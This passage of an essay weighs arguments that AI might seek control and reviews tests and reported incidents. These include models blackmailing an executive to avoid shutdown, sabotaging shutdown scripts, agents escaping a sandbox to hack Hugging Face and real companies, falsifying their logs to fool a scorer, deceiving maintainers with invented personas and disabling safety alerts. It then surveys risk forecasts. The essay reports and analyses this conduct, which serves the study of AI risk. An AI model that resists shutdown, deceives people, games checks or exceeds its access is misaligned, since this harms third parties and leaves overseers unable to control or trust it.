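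Some scientists reject the whole argument because they think it attributes human instincts to machines. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence, like horns or sharp claws, is a means to an end and does not produce a drive to dominate. People associate the two because humans descend from primates whose intelligence helped them gain rank and have offspring. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

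Zador and LeCun think that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and they add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent. Evidence from other animals supports their view to some extent. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear order of rank, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

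Boudry develops the objection in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He thinks the word "goal" misleads people because it covers two different things. The goals of living things are lasting drives that belong to a self and include a deep impulse to survive, while those of computer programs are narrow targets that depend on the situation and involve no wish to survive. In his view, a language model will do nothing indefinitely if nobody prompts it.

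Evolution gives living things interests, because their genes spread or disappear depending on what they do. Boudry sees nothing comparable in a finished language model, since deceiving people does not affect whether it is copied. He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that many AI products combine dozens of specialised models, each started for one brief job, with no lasting entity that could have interests.

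This is a strong case against machines that want power for its own sake, but Omohundro and Bostrom assume only that power is useful for other goals. A chess program that learns the game with winning as its only reward still learns to protect its queen, without any survival instinct, because players who lose their queen usually lose the game. Chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. They do not protect themselves from their users because the rules of chess include neither users nor an off switch. An agent that works on a company's computers, however, may have access to both its instructions and the software that supervises it.

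Boudry is also right that a model does nothing without input, but when a model runs as an agent, ordinary software keeps supplying that input. Companies want agents that can work longer without help. The short-lived models Drexler describes could also pursue one goal for weeks if each left notes for the next. A reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents with fairly stable goals over long periods are coming soon. If so, what training teaches these agents to do will matter more than their lack of instincts.

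### How training on long tasks could produce such aims

Reward-based training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high score. Many habits, such as formatting a tax return a certain way, help with only one kind of task, but keeping a connection open, saving computing time and finding a way around a blocked path help with nearly all long tasks, so training rewards them repeatedly.

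The pressure to prevent interruptions grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being interrupted in each hour of work, and any interruption ruins the result. The agent would complete 99% of one-hour tasks but only about 37% of 100-hour tasks (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Learning to prevent interruptions would raise its success rate by one percentage point on the short tasks and by about 63 points on the long ones.

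Most interruptions in training would presumably be crashes and lost connections, which developers want agents to deal with. But an agent might learn to prevent all interruptions, including those by people. Developers could reduce this risk by including orders to stop in the training tasks and giving full reward to agents that obey. This would work only to the extent that agents also obeyed in situations unlike those in training.

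Thorstad describes an experiment in which a similar problem arose on a small scale. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to treat collecting keys as a goal, and when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a goal that works in training leads to the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Keys were only a means of opening chests, so the agent had in effect learned to gather a resource for its own sake. An agent trained on many long tasks could come to value money or computing power in the same way.

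Rewards can also be wrong from the start. Another agent, whose score depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs at once.

Thorstad doubts that such failures would grow into catastrophes. The agents that failed were mostly very simple, and language models understand a great deal about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it said no, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

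However, a refusal in a conversation is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can recognise a terrible plan described to it. It doesn't show what an agent would do after training on thousands of long tasks that reward only results. A model can identify what people want and still act differently, as the coding agent did when it removed the log markers meant to check its honesty. But Thorstad is right that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity.

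*Institutional AI* describes a more troubling possibility, called deceptive alignment. A model might acquire a goal during training that extends beyond the end of training. If its behavior revealed this goal, further training may change the goal, so the model would have reason to work out what its trainers reward and do that for the time being. It would score well, and its trainers would see no obvious sign of a problem. Deceptive alignment requires a model that has a lasting goal and can detect that it is in training, so it is less likely in simple systems than in capable ones.

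### Wanting control and being able to take it

Even a machine with a lasting goal and no concern for people would have to consider whether a takeover would succeed. Suppose it can achieve a certain share of its goal by cooperating, while a takeover would achieve all of it if it worked and none if it failed. The attempt makes sense only if the chance of success is greater than that share. A delivery machine that already gets 95% of its parcels to customers on time would need a better than 95% chance. A machine that calculates digits of π might have only a thousandth of the computing power it could have after a takeover, so any chance above 0.1% would be enough. The danger therefore depends on how much more of its goal the machine could achieve by taking control, as well as on what it is able to do.

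Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also links the incentive to seek power to the ability to get it. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goals. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense because control over nearly everything would help with almost any goal, whereas a little more money or access might not be worth the trouble.

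In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad sets out, one premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. A separate premise is that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power. A machine could have a reason to seek complete control and still be unable to gain it. Today it would have to obtain money and computers, avoid discovery, and overcome governments and other AI systems, while still depending on people for chips, electricity and repairs.

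A machine could therefore have a reason to seek control long before it had a realistic chance of getting it. If it could plan far enough ahead, it would do better to cooperate in the meantime, since an early attempt could get it shut down or retrained. To people watching, it would then look much like a machine that had no interest in control.

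## What AI systems have done in tests and in real networks

A machine with a reason to seek control might hide it, so researchers have staged situations in which a model could gain something by acting against people. Two such studies drew wide attention in 2025. In 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems, mostly during tests of their hacking skills, although no one had set out to tempt them.

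### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model handling email for an invented company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Models rarely did harm when nothing threatened them or conflicted with their assigned goals.

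The researchers then ordered the model not to endanger anyone or use people's private affairs as leverage, and its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Anthropic attributed the behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion, in an account that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use.

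In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues at the research group Palisade gave a model simple maths problems and warned it partway through that requesting the next one would run a script to switch it off. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't mention allowing a shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow one.

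The full study covered 13 models, and their behaviour varied widely. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether occasional resistance in some models shows that future models would resist even when this led to a catastrophe. A model that avoids shutdown to finish a maths problem is weak evidence for that claim.

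### Whether the models were acting out a story

Both results have less alarming explanations. In Anthropic's scenario, the emails in one inbox told the model about a secret, a deadline and an enemy, and Boudry thinks a model in such a scenario just continues the story. In the shutdown test, the model had two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it may have prioritized the wrong one.

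Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the second explanation in July 2025. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stopped interfering. Schlatter and colleagues then tried clearer wordings of their own, and some models still interfered. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was part of the developer's standing instructions, which companies train models to put first. Ambiguity explains much of the resistance, but probably not all of it.

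To test whether the blackmail was role-play, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. If the model was only role-playing, it should have resorted to blackmail at least as often when it identified the situation as a test. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the model may have written that the situation was real as part of the role-play.

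Good behaviour in tests is less reassuring if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in test scenarios, but its responses often said that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some tests.

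A staged test cannot fully answer the objection, because someone has to write the scenario. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on this point, because the agents had ordinary technical tasks and nobody had given them a scenario about shutdown or betrayal.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had also switched off safeguards used in its public products to see what the models could do.

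Many of the tests turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tests that the agents discussed with one another.

The agents should not have been able to communicate with each other, but on 8 July one that was stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave notes in a store from which all the agents fetched software, and it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files up to 13 July.

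The agents also found ways onto the internet. There, one came across working login details for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 11 July agents broke into its servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own code on dozens of servers and copied some private data.

The attack gained the agents nothing. They had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those flags. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the program would also check their records to see how they had obtained the flags. They spent days trying to pass this check by deception, but OpenAI had not included it.

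The number of agents made a large difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If 10,000 agents try independently, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and a message board lets the others use what it found. OpenAI later found that the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. If a 100-fold reduction cut each agent's chance to one in 100,000, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one of the 10,000 got out. A safeguard that looks sufficient for one agent may therefore be inadequate for thousands.

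### What the agents were after

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could search it for motives. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. It used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Information about the scorer came up in 97 cases, solutions to tasks in 89, shared infrastructure or login details in 66, and helping other agents in 21. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

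None of these categories is power over people. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet the 66 agents interested in infrastructure and login details fit instrumental convergence fairly well, since the modest goal of passing a test was enough to make agents collect access to systems unrelated to the test.

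The prediction that AI systems would try to preserve themselves was less accurate. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could crash them or ruin their chance of passing, so that others could learn from the outcome. One agent with plenty of working time left agreed to finish early after others urged it to sacrifice itself. Most of these agents ran on the same model and had nearly the same task, so others could still pursue an agent's goal after it stopped. Agents could also be pushed into volunteering, since some recruiters put considerable pressure on those with little time left.

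The agents divided the work much as a company would. One agent, which had taken over the first agent's notes, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, so they did not act as a single mind.

Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that its task did not cover real systems outside the test. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone in charge had approved. Some agents refused to join, but of the 533 that METR found active on the board before the attack, over 90% took part.

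At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records also showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning was always about fooling the scoring program, not people. This matters for judging the agents' aims, but less for supervising them, because people read the same records.

OpenAI thinks that training contributed to the behaviour. It reviewed a training run that fed into the main model and found that elaborate cheating became more common as training went on and that rewards had reinforced it. Training on long tasks scored by results would be expected to have this effect. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose.

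### Real companies mistaken for an exercise

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in total. Anthropic had asked each model to find a flag hidden on another machine and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the tests.

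In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it realised that the company was real but kept attacking.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing it would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

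An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it identified the company as unrelated to the test and stopped without being told to. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases.

Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own and considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. This is fair for most of what happened, since people had told the models something false, but it fits less well with the four runs in which Opus 4.7 knew otherwise. The cases also bear on the objection about play-acting, because a model that believes it is in a story can do as much damage as one that means it if it is connected to the internet.

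Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves when it can, since most of the runs may have had no working connection. The count was also too low. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's AI-run search missed a fourth case, from January, in which Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the model tried and failed to abort, then entered an outside system and read a user's personal information.

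Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes a Meta model that made changes inside another company's systems after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Google acknowledged a similar case, which it traced to a misconfigured test.

### An attempt to deceive real people

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body behind RepliBench, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

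In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people, and used them to press one of the volunteers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. One agent also left messages on a public site offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used them.

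Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, a situation similar to the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But agents also overstepped when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behavior. AISI cannot say whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

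Some of the attempts nearly succeeded. AISI notes that alert people, rather than any technical barrier, stopped several of them. A volunteer with a hundred proposals to read that week might have approved this one.

### Cases outside hacking tests

In hacking tests, models are told to attack something, so it is less surprising when they attack the wrong target. Agents have also overstepped in work where nobody asked for an attack.

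NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* describes a case at Meta in March. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on the staff forum without asking him. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed company and user data to unauthorised staff for about two hours. The agent needed no special access to cause this, because the employee carried out its advice.

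In September OpenAI announced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six new cases, which ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarises. One model, asked to find some earnings figures, searched for other people's access keys and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and presented them as real. Another model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it could disregard its normal limits. OpenAI found 27 examples of this. The company cautions that the six cases do not show how common such behaviour is.

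Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accused OpenAI's agents of breaking into Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In June an agent had entered through a public portal for Medicare statistics and reached files that were not public. Researchers at Transluce found that agents linked to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an office of the US Department of Education. Tom's Guide reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

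The closest case to an AI system gathering resources for their own sake involved ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers working on ROME reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency, which turns computing power into money, though nobody had asked it to. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. Such counts also rise when more people are looking for incidents, as they certainly were after the Hugging Face incident.

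On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. The company suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

### How long it took people to notice

| Case | Agents began | People found out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July |
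| Anthropic's first three cases | April, for the earliest | 24 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July |

AISI did best. Its security staff saw unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had already been active for three days.

OpenAI had the most warning. In May its agents were already leaving each other notes during training, and late that month one of its teams saw this and also saw agents reach the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what the team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the team's first observation, OpenAI got the alert that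 exposed the agents. Even then, programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts, OpenAI learned of its part in the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and was told they already had been.

OpenAI uses software elsewhere to monitor its models' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring when testing its stronger models. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

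Finding out exactly what had happened was also slow. METR had about 1,300 records to go through, most of them far too long for a person to read, so it relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. These agents made errors and often adopted the attackers' point of view, and METR could not rule out that they had lied.

Once people acted, the agents lost what they had gained. Hugging Face locked them out, and some waited for access to return. Many of the most important coordinators had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Other agents turned to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. In November, Stuart Russell called this a significant loss of control. It was, but it ended when OpenAI stopped the runs and locked the main model away.

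Clearing up after the agents was less effective than stopping them. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared store in early July, it wiped the agents' first message board without realising how important it had been. By the end of 8 July, new agents had built another. They could do this without remembering the first because they had the same training and ran into the same obstacles.

One of the METR investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. A later, smaller case gives some reason for that fear. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's agents, while working on two internal coding tasks, had weakened and switched off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaving models. No one outside the company was affected. OpenAI said it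 had no satisfying explanation yet and is examining whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

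## Forecasts of losing control and how well founded they are

The METR investigator who thought July's attack might be the last warning shot was making a forecast. People have made forecasts about machines taking control for so long that we can now check parts of the older ones.

### Predictions with dates

In his 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing thought people might turn off the machines' power. He was less hopeful in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about the same time. He expected that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control "at some stage", as Butler had described in *Erewhon*. Turing gave no date, so the forecast cannot be tested against a deadline.

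Turing did put a date on a smaller claim. He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of exchanging typed messages with both. No program managed this in 2000. In 2025, about 25 years later than Turing predicted, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. This tests only the first half of his argument, because a machine can pass for a person in a chat without being in charge of anything.

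In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take 10 trillion operations per second, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2030. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, with minds comparable to a lizard's around 2010, a mouse's around 2020, a monkey's around 2030 and a human's around 2040. He thought robots would then take over all work and eventually succeed us, which he welcomed because he regarded them as humanity's children.

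The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec expected. By 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could do more than 10 trillion operations per second. Robots have taken longer than he expected. In 2010 shops sold robot vacuum cleaners, but not the all-purpose household robot he had forecast by then. The abilities also came in a different order, since programs could write passable essays before any robot could reliably clear a table. The last part of his timetable, in which machines succeed us, cannot be tested before the 2040s.

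Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has a mixed record too. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he now admits that he was out by about a factor of three, which would move the date to around 2031. All these forecasts concern what machines can do, so their record doesn't show whether very capable machines end up in control.

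### A probability built from six premises

There are no past machine takeovers to count, so some people split the prediction into premises and estimate how likely each one is. The best-known attempt is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written in 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability of a catastrophe by 2070, with each premise estimated on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

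| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, of a trillion dollars or more | 65% |
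| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what the future could have been worth | 95% |

Carlsmith's estimates for the six premises multiply to about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). A reader who finds each premise 90% likely gets 53%. Raising each of Carlsmith's estimates by ten percentage points, and the last one to 100%, gives about 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Hardly anyone can say whether a premise like the third deserves 40% or 50%, so the method cannot distinguish a risk of 2% from one of 13%.

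Dividing the forecast into premises shows which estimates a piece of news should change. If the progress of the last few years persuades someone to put the first two premises at 95% each, the total rises from 5% to about 9%, although they have learned nothing new about whether such systems would seek power or succeed. Carlsmith raised his own total to more than 10% in May 2022.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes* makes another estimate of this kind, using a model of many scenarios. It assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, by 2070. It then gives a probability of about 6% for an existential catastrophe through loss of control and about 12% for one connected with AGI in any way. Carlsmith's figure is about 8%, assuming his first premise is true. The similarity between 6% and 8% adds only limited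 support to either estimate, because both rely on judgements by people who had read much the same literature. On the paper's estimate, about half the danger would remain even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages gives a low estimate, which some critics think is too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above one half.

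Multiplying the average probabilities of each step can understate the risk of an AI disaster. Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Someone who averages these gets 50% for each step and 12.5% for all three. The correct figure is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. Carlsmith's method allows for this because he estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, but a person filling in the numbers may still not adjust them enough.

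Nate Soares, also of MIRI, raised this kind of objection when he reviewed Carlsmith's work in 2021. Another weakness is that a chain describes only one route to disaster and leaves out the others. People also hesitate to give a premise 98% even when they can't think of a way it could fail.

However, the same method can be applied to the conditions for staying in control. If people stay in control only when six things all go well, and each has a 90% chance, the risk of losing control is 47%. The result depends heavily on whether someone lists the conditions for disaster or the conditions for safety. So the six premises are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a number they could agree on.

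### What researchers say when asked

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported one of the first surveys to collect such judgements from hundreds of people. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. Respondents put the chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three, though "badly" could include many outcomes other than losing control.

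AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered in October 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

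AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the same question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In Portfolio's combined figures for three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

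The doubling of the median may reflect only a small shift in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double if a modest share of them change their answer from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points. The answers predate 2026, so they can't show how the attack on Hugging Face affected opinion.

The wording of the question makes a large difference to the forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 a separate group was asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The group's median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the same outcomes caused by AI advances in general. The two medians cannot both be right, because a catastrophe with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Mentioning loss of control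 probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

Forecast dates are just as sensitive to how the question is framed. In the 2024 survey, respondents on the whole saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, down from 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when AI Impacts asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

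The wording may also suggest a danger that respondents would not have raised themselves, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Portfolio mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. The two results are compatible, since someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents were seriously concerned about AI helping to spread false information, and 46% about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

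### Who answers

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance, but they compared people by characteristics such as where they work, which can't show whether those with strong views about AI risk were more likely to answer. AI Impacts also thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because these companies now publish less in the venues it samples from.

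Who is asked changes the result far more than any of this. The organisers of a public event at Harvard put almost the same question to their audience, and the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to come, and the organisers' version of the question added a reference to AI development continuing unimpeded.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. The largest group, 37.9%, expected the main danger of the next ten years to come from malicious people.

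The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2050, using a definition close to that of AI Impacts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg gave 60 to 80%, while others thought the evidence very weak. A third group declined to give a number because too little is known, an answer that most surveys have no way to count.

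Palisade Research, the group behind the shutdown tests, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

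### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out whether argument would bring people's forecasts closer together. The participants were 80 experts on various dangers to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. They worked in teams for months, and the institute paid them for persuasive arguments as well as for forecasts. It published the results in 2023.

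The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions, some of which now have answers, does not show who is right about control. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But when the institute compared individuals, those who had done better on short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction.

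In a later project, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After eight weeks, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at about 40% and 30%, though these covered a broader set of very bad outcomes. Much of their disagreement was about how fast AI would develop and how long people would have to adapt. If AI can now do in a few years what the sceptics expected to take many decades, they should be somewhat less confident in their low forecast for this century.

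The institute also runs a standing panel. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, called these surveys the best attempt it knew of to put numbers on AI. It concluded that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, though the odds that it will are worryingly high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the panel's median expert predicted AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast concerns how much AI will change society, not who will be in control. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also easy to misread. Suppose a panel's median answers are an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it will arrive by 2050. Together, these answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but a headline might say that experts expect it by then.

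### The warnings of late 2026

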